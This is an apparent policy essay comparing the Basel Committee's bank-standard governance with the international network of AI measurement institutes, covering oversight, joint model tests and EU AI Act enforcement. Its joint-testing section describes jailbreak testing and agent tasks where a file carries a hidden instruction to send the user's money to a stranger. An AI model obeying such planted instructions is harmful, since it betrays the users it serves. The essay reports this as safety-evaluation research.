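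Banks have become much stronger since then. According to the committee's regular monitoring, the average common equity ratio of large international banks rose from about 7% in mid-2011 to about 13% in 2022. The leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and so avoids doubts about their reliability, also rose, from about 3.5% to about 6%. At that ratio, a bank with €1 trillion of assets can absorb about €60 billion of losses, up from €35 billion.

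The rise in bank capital is only partly due to Basel III, because national stress tests and extra national requirements also contributed. Some economists think capital is still far too low. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argued in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) for equity of 20% to 30% of total assets. Basel III's minimum leverage ratio is 3%, so a bank that holds only the minimum is insolvent after losing a little over 3% of its assets.

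The two big tests since then have not settled the matter. Banks kept lending during the pandemic in 2020, but governments were supporting their borrowers heavily. In March 2023 Credit Suisse collapsed about five weeks after reporting a common equity ratio of 14.1%, well above its requirement. Its customers had stopped trusting it, and no plausible capital ratio would have restored their trust quickly. Silicon Valley Bank failed in the same month after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The United States had exempted it from Basel's liquidity requirement, so its failure is better evidence about American implementation than about the standard.

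Basel III has probably made the banking system considerably safer. But good results are a weak substitute for accountability, because the public learns whether a standard worked only in the next crisis. They would also be a more convincing substitute if bad results had consequences for those responsible. Jaime Caruana, who chaired the committee when it completed Basel II, became head of the Bank for International Settlements in 2009. Nout Wellink, who became chair in 2006, stayed on to lead the work on Basel III. It would be unfair to blame either of them for Basel II, which 13 countries agreed by consensus, and their experience may well have helped. But consensus also makes it hard to hold anyone in particular responsible for a mistake.

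### What the main reforms would fix

The main proposals deal with different failures, and several have already had a trial somewhere:

| Reform | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty | Legislatures see a standard only after regulators have agreed it | Slow to ratify and to correct | The FSB considered one in 2012 and rejected it |
| Published minutes | Outsiders cannot see who wanted what, or why | Stiffer debate and more private deals | Central banks and accounting standard-setters publish theirs |
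| A duty to answer comments | The committee can ignore a good objection | Extra months of work | National regulators do it; the FSB often does so voluntarily |
| Wider membership | Countries under pressure to comply have no say | Consensus takes longer | The committee expanded in 2009 |
| An ombudsman or public advocate | People without money or expertise go unheard | Staff, and disputes over who appoints them | The UN and many US states have one for other purposes |
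| National negotiating mandates | Negotiators have few instructions from home | Less room for compromise | Used for trade, and in a weaker form for insurance |

A treaty would give parliaments the most power but is the least likely to happen. Barr thinks the FSB was right to reject one, because a treaty would make it harder for countries to set stricter rules and would give banks a new chance to press for weaker ones. Ratification can also take years. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to give emerging economies more votes, but the US Congress delayed approval for years and the change took effect only in January 2016. By contrast, the Basel Committee could correct its leverage ratio in 2019 without asking any parliament.

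Publishing minutes would be much easier. The International Accounting Standards Board, whose standards more than 140 jurisdictions require, debates in public and broadcasts its meetings. It also publishes staff papers, the reasons for each standard and any dissenting opinions. The comparison is imperfect because the board's members do not represent national agencies and have less to bargain over. Barr adds that secrecy can work like a secret ballot, since a lobbyist can't check whether an official kept a promise. On balance, Barr still favours more openness, partly because it would help national regulators to see which parts of a standard were concessions and write stricter rules at home. Delayed publication would keep most of this benefit and avoid much of the harm.

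A duty to answer comments would have forced the committee to explain its response to the 2001 warning about Basel II. The European Commission published an analysis of the 128 comments it received on its own version of Basel II, so the work is manageable. Barr and Miller warn that if procedures become too demanding, negotiators may move their talks to a less formal group. A requirement to give reasons for rejecting the main objections seems light enough to avoid this, though it would not change who writes the comment letters.

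Peihani proposes a "proxy advocate" to speak for underrepresented groups in the Basel Committee's consultations, and a separate body to oversee the committee's work. Many American states pay a public advocate to argue for consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices. An advocate in Basel would need access to banks' confidential data to be of much use, and the committee would probably resist granting it.

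An ombudsman suits complaints from named people or firms better than objections to a general rule. The UN Security Council created one in 2009 for people on its al-Qaida sanctions list. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member refers the case to the full council. Barr has criticised the lack of similar protection for firms that the FSB names as systemically important. An ombudsman could hear such a firm's complaint but could contribute little to a dispute over whether an output floor should be 70% or 75%.

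Wider membership has caused fewer problems than sceptics feared. Barr warned that the FSB's plenary, which then had 64 members, was already unwieldy, and doubted that having one country represent a group of others would improve its decisions. Yet the enlarged Basel Committee agreed the first Basel III package in about 18 months, and the long delay over the output floor came mainly from a dispute between American and European members, who had belonged from the start. A few more seats for Africa and Latin America would probably do little harm, but they would not help much unless the new members could afford enough specialists to make use of them.

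National mandates would influence negotiators before they make a deal, as few of the other reforms would. Barr and Miller object that a single American position would hide the kind of disagreements between agencies that taught the public so much about Basel II. The 2003 notice avoided this problem by asking for public comment without binding the agencies to one position. Barr later proposed that national regulators seek public comment in this way before they agree to global standards. The American agencies don't seem to have done so for the final Basel III standards, although their earlier notice had drawn comments from many more community groups than the Basel Committee's consultation.

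## What does the international network of AI safety institutes do, and who oversees it?

The AI institutes' network has so far done little that anyone would want to overturn. Since November 2024 it has run three joint tests of AI models, published a short statement of what its members agree on, and written one guidance document. It sets no minimum scores and does not grade its members. But it seems to have no charter, oversight body or procedure for public comment. If it gained influence like the Basel Committee's, it would start with fewer controls than the committee has.

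### From Seoul to San Diego

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In about a page, the leaders wrote that they might share tests, data sets and information about models "where appropriate", and expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They did not promise money, set deadlines or create a body.

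This is the closest thing the network has to a founding text, and *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the think tank CSIS, describes it as one. Germany and Italy signed it but did not become members, while Kenya became a member without having signed. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has no published criteria for joining.

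The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency, they agreed a mission statement under which the network "is intended to be a forum that brings together technical expertise". They also agreed on six qualities that assessments of AI risk should have, including transparency and reproducibility. The members were due to discuss governance, structure and the frequency of meetings in San Francisco, but they do not seem to have published what they decided.

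The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new name without the word "safety". The UK became coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and US governments had already dropped the word from the names of their own institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

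The network changed its stated mission as well as its name. In its 2024 mission statement, it aimed for a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". It now says it wants to improve the science of measuring AI so that businesses and governments can adopt AI with confidence. No parliament had to approve the change, because none had approved the original mission.

### Three joint tests

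The network's joint tests were mostly experiments in how to test:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, Japan and UK | Singapore and UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four, all unnamed |
| Subject | Arithmetic, reading and general knowledge | Harmful or manipulative requests | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents |
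| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| US listed as taking part | Yes | No | No |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and got different scores. Singapore measured 89.9%, while the British and American results were around 95% and 96%. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the teams compared their code and logs to find out why. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods to pick out its final answer. Once they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

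The gap was wider on a reading test, because the two teams had chosen different methods, not because either had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 when the Americans gave it more carefully prepared instructions and told it to reason step by step, and 73.3 when the British gave it basic instructions. If a law required a score of 80, the model would pass the American test and fail the British one. Whoever chooses a test's settings therefore has much of the power over the result, just as whoever sets the risk weights has much of the power over a capital requirement.

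In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages, though generally within 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The report names the two models, Mistral and Gemma, but does not show which results came from which, so it is little help to a company choosing between them.

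The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task. Some of the tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. There were 156 tasks in each language. On average, one model handled 46% of them safely (about 72) and the other 23% (about 36).

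These figures are less alarming than they look. An agent passed a criminal task only by refusing it outright. It failed a harmless task if it refused, and failed some harmless tasks if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks, so the pass rate reflects incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also notes that each combination of model and language was run only once, and that a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. It says that test results "are not the primary focus".

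Testers often use one AI model to mark another's answers, because human markers are slow and expensive. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI judges disagreed with human markers about 23% and 28% of the time on average. They were too lenient in most languages, so an institute that relied on them alone would pass too many unsafe agents.

The British, Australian and EU institutes ran the hacking tests and found that agents had run into faults in the test computers in 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tests may therefore have understated what the agents could do, which is more worrying in a safety test than overstating it.

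No fourth joint exercise seems to have followed. The three so far have been useful research, and their reports describe their own weaknesses more openly than the Basel Committee's press releases describe its discussions. But the second and third reports don't show which company's model got which scores, so no developer had to answer for a poor result in those tests.

### What the members agree on

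The network published its first statement of consensus in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It lists eight points, most of which would be hard to dispute. An evaluator should decide what a test is for before running it, explain the methods well enough for others to repeat them, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. It leaves five questions open, including how much evaluators should publish when their methods could help someone misuse a model.

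The network, now abbreviated to NAAIMES, published the guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), when members met in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It gives fairly detailed advice on running existing automated tests, such as sets of multiple-choice questions.

One recommendation covers adjusting the instructions given to a model, the effort that separated the American and British reading scores. An evaluator may need to make such adjustments to see what a model can do, but making them on the same questions that produce the final score is like practising on the exam paper. The document suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final score. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 150 for adjustments and report the result on the other 50. A footnote calls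 these percentages a rule of thumb.

The document leaves out most of what people worry about in advanced AI, including tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, a model's tendency to behave badly, and how much a model helps someone do harm. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so it sets no score that counts as safe. The network plans to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

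The members claim no authority for any of this. NAAIMES describes its document as "aimed at supporting" evaluators and "intended to complement existing work". But the members also aim to build "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring AI, so they want others to follow their lead. Throughout the document, NAAIMES tells evaluators what they "should" do. This guidance has no legal force, though a regulator or a customer could require it.

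The existing work is largely American. The document builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a set of draft guidelines from CAISI, and refers evaluators to it at almost every step. It also cites British and Singaporean guidance. NIST noted in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the February consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts". According to the same announcement, CAISI takes part to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". As in Basel, a member with a large technical staff and a finished draft has an advantage over one with neither.

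### Who decides, and who can comment

The members appear to decide by consensus. Their February statement lists what they agree on and records that attendees could not agree how flexible templates for test reports should be, but it does not name who was on which side. The members have not published a voting rule, minutes or full attendance lists. It is also unclear how long the British coordinator's role will last or who will choose the next coordinator.

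Outsiders can attend the network's meetings if they are invited, which makes the meetings more open than the Basel Committee's. AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from other governments were invited to San Francisco. Industry representatives and other technical organisations went to San Diego, where their discussions with members helped produce the list of open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions industry leaders and civil society organisations at the Seoul meeting.

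The Basel Committee publishes drafts and normally gives anyone 90 days to comment. The AI institutes' network does not appear to have published a draft of its guidance or asked for comments on it. CAISI, an American agency, did ask for public comments on its own draft guidelines, so writing to CAISI was probably the best chance a charity in Nairobi or London had of influencing the network's first document.

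Under the guidance, evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. The members have not published a similar record of how they chose their recommendations. The omission hardly matters for guidance on multiple-choice tests, but it would matter more for a document on which AI agents are safe enough to release.

Before the first meeting, researchers proposed a more formal arrangement than the coordinator the members have so far chosen. *Safer together*, a 2024 essay connected with the think tank The Future Society, proposed a secretariat that would draft terms of reference and manage the admission of members. The secretariat could rotate between countries, stay in one, or sit inside an organisation such as the OECD. The essay also warned about capture by the AI industry and recommended including civil society groups in the network. *Key questions for the International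 Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) also proposed a secretariat, along with different tiers of membership.

### Oversight at home

Since no international body oversees the network, anyone who wants to hold it to account has to start with a member institute and that institute's own government. Five of the ten members show how much the options vary:

| Member | Legal basis | Reporting line | Parliamentary scrutiny | Requests for documents |
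|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers created it in 2023 without legislation | A government minister | Select committees can call for evidence | Freedom of Information Act, with many exemptions |
| US CAISI | The Commerce Department created it inside NIST, which has its own statute | NIST, then the commerce secretary | Congress funds NIST and can call officials to testify | Freedom of Information Act, with exemptions |
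| EU AI Office | A Commission decision of January 2024, plus powers under the AI Act | The European Commission | The European Parliament can question the Commission and, in the extreme, dismiss it | EU law on access to documents, with appeal to a court |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | The government created it inside the industry ministry in 2024 | A government minister | Committees can call ministers and officials | Access to Information Act, with exemptions |
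| Singapore AI Safety Institute | The government gave the role to a university research centre in 2024 | Works with an agency of the digital ministry | Members can question the minister | No freedom of information law |

Most of these institutes answer much more directly to elected politicians than central banks do. A British minister can redirect the AI Security Institute without asking Parliament. The US commerce secretary renamed the American institute and gave it new tasks in June 2025 without a new law. Congress can cut NIST's budget but not the Federal Reserve's. The AI institutes are therefore more accountable than bank supervisors under the delegation model, in which the powerful answer to those who gave them their power.

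But control by a minister doesn't guarantee that anyone else can ask questions. In July 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the AI Security Institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. It had no confirmation until September, when the institute offered a date on which members would be away for their party conferences. After almost two months of trying to arrange the meeting, the committee's chair complained in a letter to the institute's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). One badly handled request doesn't prove that the institute avoids scrutiny, and the inquiry was not about the network.

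Information requests have had mixed results in Britain. In September 2024 someone asked how the institute had chosen guests for an invitation-only conference, held in San Francisco just after the network's first meeting began. DSIT's *Response* (2024), from the science ministry that then housed the institute, disclosed part of the information within a week. In a later reply, the government said it had looked for people with hands-on experience of the technical work.

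A request for the network's own papers would probably be less successful. DSIT's *Response* (2025) to a request about a minister's meetings with technology companies cites national security, international relations, unfinished policy and commercial interests as grounds for withholding some material. The exemption for international relations also covers information that another government supplied in confidence. It could therefore keep much of what the network's members send each other from the public, as confidentiality rules do with Basel papers.

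The EU AI Office stands out because it is also a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. Companies can challenge these decisions in the EU courts. The office's staff also do technical work for the network, including running some of the hacking tests in 2025, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes. A court could review a fine based on one of the network's methods, but probably not the method itself, much as with the banking guidelines that the EU's top court has considered.

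Singapore has the weakest arrangements for outside scrutiny, which matters because its institute has done much of the network's work. The institute helped lead all three joint tests, ran most of the second and led the analysis of fraud and data leaks in the third. A journalist who wanted the working papers could not make a legal demand for them in Singapore and would have to ask another member's government, which could refuse in order to protect its relations with Singapore.

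### Countries outside the network

China is the most important country missing from the network. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out that China attended the Bletchley Park summit but was not among the network's initial members. China has not joined since. The Basel Committee admitted China in 2009, when it could no longer plausibly write world banking standards without the country. Chinese companies build some of the world's leading AI models, so a network without China cannot claim to represent everyone who will have to use its methods.

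India is not a member either, although the network's members planned to meet at the AI summit India hosted in February 2026. Kenya is the only African member, just as South Africa is the only African member of the Basel Committee. Germany and Italy are not members themselves but are represented indirectly through the EU. Being outside does these countries little harm while the network publishes only advice. But if its tests became a condition of selling AI abroad, developers in China and India would face rules their governments had no part in writing.

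### Access to the models

Unlike bank supervisors, who can order banks to hand over loan data, most AI safety institutes can't order companies to hand over models, so they depend on agreements. The British and American institutes made agreements with several developers, and by November 2024 they had jointly tested an Anthropic model. But Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, reported that Britain seemed to be moving away from forcing developers to release their models for testing. By September 2026 leading companies had voluntarily committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

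The first two joint tests avoided the problem by using models that anyone can download. A closed model runs only on computers that the developer controls or approves, so test results can depend on what access the evaluators have. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were on or off, but usually only the developer can switch them off. It also warns that a provider may serve a weaker version of a model, or change its settings, in ways that are hard to detect from the scores.

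An institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, since a developer that dislikes a published result could offer less access next time. The EU AI Office has the most protection against this pressure because it can demand access by law. The other institutes need either similar powers or a government willing to back them in a dispute.

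## Could AI test methods become binding in practice as bank standards did?

The EU AI Office is the network member most likely to turn a shared test method into a requirement for companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers come from EU law, not the network. But the office has to choose how to test models, and the network writes advice on how to do this.

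### Through the EU's code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it have to explain how else they comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply another way.

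The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers only the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this would mean 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under the code, these companies must use techniques that are at least "state of the art" to find out what a model can do. The code defines this as going beyond "best practice", which means the method "accepted amongst providers" of such models as the best. Ten governments could therefore endorse a method without making it best practice, because that depends on whether the companies accept it.

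The network's existing guidance could matter sooner through an exemption that lets a developer skip testing by outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that counts as a safe reference. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on suitable quick benchmarks. The network's guidance is about automated tests of this kind.

Suppose the older model answers 40% of a set of hacking questions correctly with basic instructions, and the new one answers 39%. With careful instructions and more time to reason, the older model reaches 44% and the new one 51%. The new model then meets the condition only under the basic settings. The choice of settings would therefore help decide whether anyone outside the company tests the model, even though nobody has set a minimum score.

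For AI test methods to become binding in practice, the AI Office would have to treat the network's advice as the state of the art. The office has a reason to use outside methods, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The code's chairs had wanted 100 in the office's safety unit. But the Commission can also draw on its own research arm, which recently published six studies of methods and benchmarks that could shape enforcement, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*.

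### Standards bodies, buyers and auditors

A formal standards body could adopt a network method. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sketched three ways for the institutes to work with such bodies, and UK AISI wrote in July that the network's work would need continued coordination with standards bodies. This work does not seem to have produced a standard yet. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a national body would have to propose the method, and two-thirds of the countries taking an active part would have to approve it. The process often takes about three years. China and India both vote at ISO, so this route would give countries outside the network a say.

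A voluntary standard from a body like ISO can also gain legal force through trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their product regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002 Peru relied on a voluntary food standard to win a case about which species traders could sell as sardines in the EU. The rule covers goods, so it would apply more readily to AI inside a car than to a chatbot. It also covers only standards from bodies that all WTO members can join, so the network's own documents would not qualify.

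Governments can act more quickly through purchasing, because a buyer can set conditions without a new law. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). That order does not concern dangerous capabilities, and no government seems to have written one of the network's test methods into a contract. If a large government did, developers that sell the same model to every customer might well use the method for all of them.

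The United States could also reach binding tests through audits. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms partly as "police yourselves". The companies have since accepted deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

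If each company writes its own minimum standard, an auditor can check only whether the company meets it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a stricter answer. Auditors who want an outside standard could use the network's guidance, but it covers only tests of models, so it would not help them judge a company's security or chain of command.

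Congress or a regulator would still have to make the commitments compulsory. The White House was considering this in September, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That month, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). CAISI, the American member of the network, belongs to the same department, so the board would have easy access to CAISI's methods. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

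### A hypothetical developer in Bengaluru

In a hypothetical case, the network's members agree on a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The test has 100 tasks, and a task counts as solved if the model succeeds in any of ten attempts.

Suppose a company in Bengaluru has a model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at each of the 100 tasks. With one attempt per task, it would score about 10. With ten independent attempts, its chance of solving a task at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so it would score about 65. The AI Office adopts the ten-attempt method and decides that a score above 50 shows a need for stronger safeguards. The network has set no pass mark, but its choice of ten attempts puts the model above the office's threshold.

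Ten attempts may be the right choice, since a criminal can also keep trying. But if the company blocks users after two failed attacks, a test with two attempts would be more realistic, and the model would score about 19. India is not in the network and the members published no draft, so the company had no chance to make this point while the method could still be changed.

The company would be able to defend itself later. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. The company can see the documents that the findings cite, with business secrets removed, and can object to an outside expert who lacks independence. It can also challenge a fine in the EU courts. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. This company has a turnover of €200 million, so 3% would be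 €6 million and it could be fined up to €15 million.

None of these rights gives it much power to challenge the test method. The right to see the file does not cover the authorities' correspondence and internal documents, which would probably include the network's discussion of how many attempts to allow. A judge may also be reluctant to overrule technical experts on such a question. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding before opening proceedings.

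The test could spread beyond the EU if, for example, a bank in Singapore asked for the score before buying the model, or a regulator in Brazil copied the method. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the EU's code could shape global expectations of developers. India's parliament could question its own ministers, but those ministers had no part in the decision.

### How far the comparison with Basel holds

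| | Basel Committee | AI institutes' network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of standards | Numerical minimums, such as 8% capital and a 72.5% output floor | Advice on method, with no pass mark |
| Commitment to implement | Members promise it in the charter, by dates the committee sets | None |
| Peer grading | Four published grades | None |
| Market sanctions | None of its own, but foreign regulators and investors may react | None of its own; the EU can restrict a model under EU law |
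| Openness | Closed meetings, but published drafts and normally 90 days for comment | Some invited outsiders at meetings, but apparently no published drafts |
| Parliamentary reporting | No duty to report; parliaments question their own regulators | No duty to report; parliaments question their own ministers or institutes |
| Route to a court | Only against the national rule or decision | Only against a national or EU decision that uses a method |

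On paper, the network has far less power than the Basel Committee, and its members have promised each other almost nothing. It sets no pass mark, but this protects companies less than it seems to, because the choice of test method can itself change the result. In the hypothetical case, changing only the method moved the score from 10 to 65. The network also doesn't grade its members on whether they keep their promises, but this matters even less at present because they have made none that could be graded.

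Secrecy could become a bigger problem for AI tests than it is in banking. The Basel Committee hides its debates but publishes its risk weights, so a bank can calculate its own requirement. An AI test may lose its value once the questions are public, because developers can train a model on them. Published questions about weapons could also help someone build them. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute favours openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold sensitive data sets and details of successful jailbreaks. The Commission can even require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. A company could therefore fail a test that it has never seen and no outside researcher can check.

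EU law contains a partial remedy. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, a company can name outside lawyers and technical experts who may normally read the unredacted documents, provided they do not share the contents with anyone, including the company. The network could similarly let a few trusted reviewers from non-member countries inspect its confidential tests.

Bank examiners do not need a bank's consent, but most AI institutes rely on voluntary access. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets out terms for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these terms, the companies should not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert had with developers in at least the 12 months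 before an evaluation. The network seems to have published no such rule for its own members, although a government institute can depend on a company for access even without taking its money.

### What writers on AI have taken from bank regulation

Several proposals would give AI a body like those in finance. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman suggested a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled partly on the Financial Stability Board, and wanted AI companies to take part in governance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described four possible kinds of institution, one of which would set safety standards, help countries implement them and monitor compliance. The main difficulties it listed were persuading countries to take part, keeping up with fast-changing risks and staying within a sensible remit.

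In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation, modelled partly on the Financial Action Task Force, that would certify countries instead of companies. Members could refuse products that contain AI from uncertified countries. This would add the market sanctions that the AI institutes' network now lacks and put non-members at a much greater disadvantage.

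*Who Can Say No?* (2026) borrows from bank supervision in more detail. It praises the way supervisors work inside banks, with powers that range from sending a letter to withdrawing a licence, and use the milder powers far more often than the strongest. It proposes starting with a contract between AI companies and their supervisor and later turning it into law. It also acknowledges that the Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power. This is a good example, but it concerns national supervision. Basel standards became effective because the committee's members already had legal powers over banks, and most of the AI institutes have no such powers over developers.

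*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts six Basel III mechanisms to AI, including the countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom. Under the Basel Committee's guide, the buffer starts when a country's ratio of credit to GDP is more than 2 percentage points above its trend, and rises linearly to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. National authorities can set a different buffer but should publicly explain the guide's figure. The paper proposes a similar public index of surges in AI, with stricter requirements when the index is high and a coordinator who must respond to it publicly. Small and open-source projects would face lighter duties.

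The duty to respond in public is worth copying whether or not the index is adopted. The index would be hard to calibrate. Economists chose the credit measure after studying decades of booms and banking crises, and it is still often misleading. The paper acknowledges that its index could not distinguish real acceleration from companies racing each other, but it makes a good case against fixed thresholds, which give companies a reason to stay just below them.

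A capital requirement helps even when supervisors have misjudged the risk, because capital absorbs losses from any cause. An AI test that misses a dangerous ability offers no such protection, and a good score may do harm by making people less careful. This is a reason to subject a test to the strongest possible criticism before anyone relies on it.

### The case for leaving the network alone

The opposite worry is that the network is too weak to need any of these controls, because it has produced so little. The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments from its own companies. On this view, untested models are a much greater risk to the public than a committee that advises on how to run multiple-choice tests.

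Formal procedure also takes time. The Basel Committee needed more than two and a half years to stop banks from making their figures look better around the reporting date. An AI test that took as long would probably be ready only after the models it was meant for had gone out of use. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp warned that a central body could be slow to respond and difficult to reform, and might have to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak ones that many do.

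Members can also leave, as the American bank regulators left the climate network. If the AI institutes' network adopted hearings, appeals and reporting duties, the United States and Britain, which have already tested models jointly outside it, might do their serious work together in private. The other members would lose the little influence they have, and outsiders would see even less of the work.

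These arguments are convincing against heavy controls today but weaker against light ones. The Basel Committee's history shows the risk of waiting. It did not publish a charter until 2013, 25 years after its first capital accord. By then its members had little reason to give up any control, and the charter largely described what they already did.

### Safeguards that are cheap now

A public charter for the network would need only a few pages. It could set out who may join, how members choose the coordinator, whether one member can block a decision, and what the network will not do without the consent of member governments, such as setting pass marks. If the members have already settled these questions in private, they only need to publish the answers.

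Comment periods would delay guidance, but not by much. The network published its first guidance about five months after its statement of consensus. Taking comments for thirty days would have extended that to about six months, plus some time to read the replies. The members could also publish a short explanation of why they rejected the main objections. If they needed to warn urgently about a dangerous ability, they could publish first and take comments afterwards. Companies would presumably write most of the letters, as banks do in Basel, so the institutes would have to invite universities, civil society groups and non-member governments directly.

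Members could also publish their disagreements, naming the institutes on each side. The usual defence of secrecy, that negotiators need room to trade concessions, applies poorly to a scientific question. In the network's first joint exercise, the most useful finding came from two institutes that reported different scores. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum likewise asks companies to let evaluators explain where their conclusions differ.

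Each institute should also keep its drafts, test logs and notes, under a rule like the one the American bank regulator adopted this May. This is the cheapest safeguard on the list and the hardest to add later, because nobody can investigate records that no longer exist. Each year the institutes would also write a short joint report, which every government would send to its legislature. It would cover the work done, the positions members took and any regulator known to be using a network method. If the report covered only finished work, it would not reveal negotiating positions in advance.

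The companies may find it awkward to object. When President Trump signed an order in June on the review of advanced models, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for safety frameworks from "democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise and broad stakeholder input" (Fortune, 2026).

### When to add the heavier ones

Stronger controls would include a duty to answer every serious objection, a formal voice for countries outside the network, and independent review of confidential tests. The best time to require them is when a public authority first gives a network method legal consequences. This could happen when a regulator relies on the method in a decision about a named company, when a law or government contract requires it, or when a formal standard is based on it. Other possible triggers, such as a larger budget or more members, are weak evidence of whether anyone has to follow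 the method.

A pass mark or a system of grades should count as well, even if every document is still labelled voluntary. Either would make it much easier for regulators and customers to treat the network's advice as a requirement.

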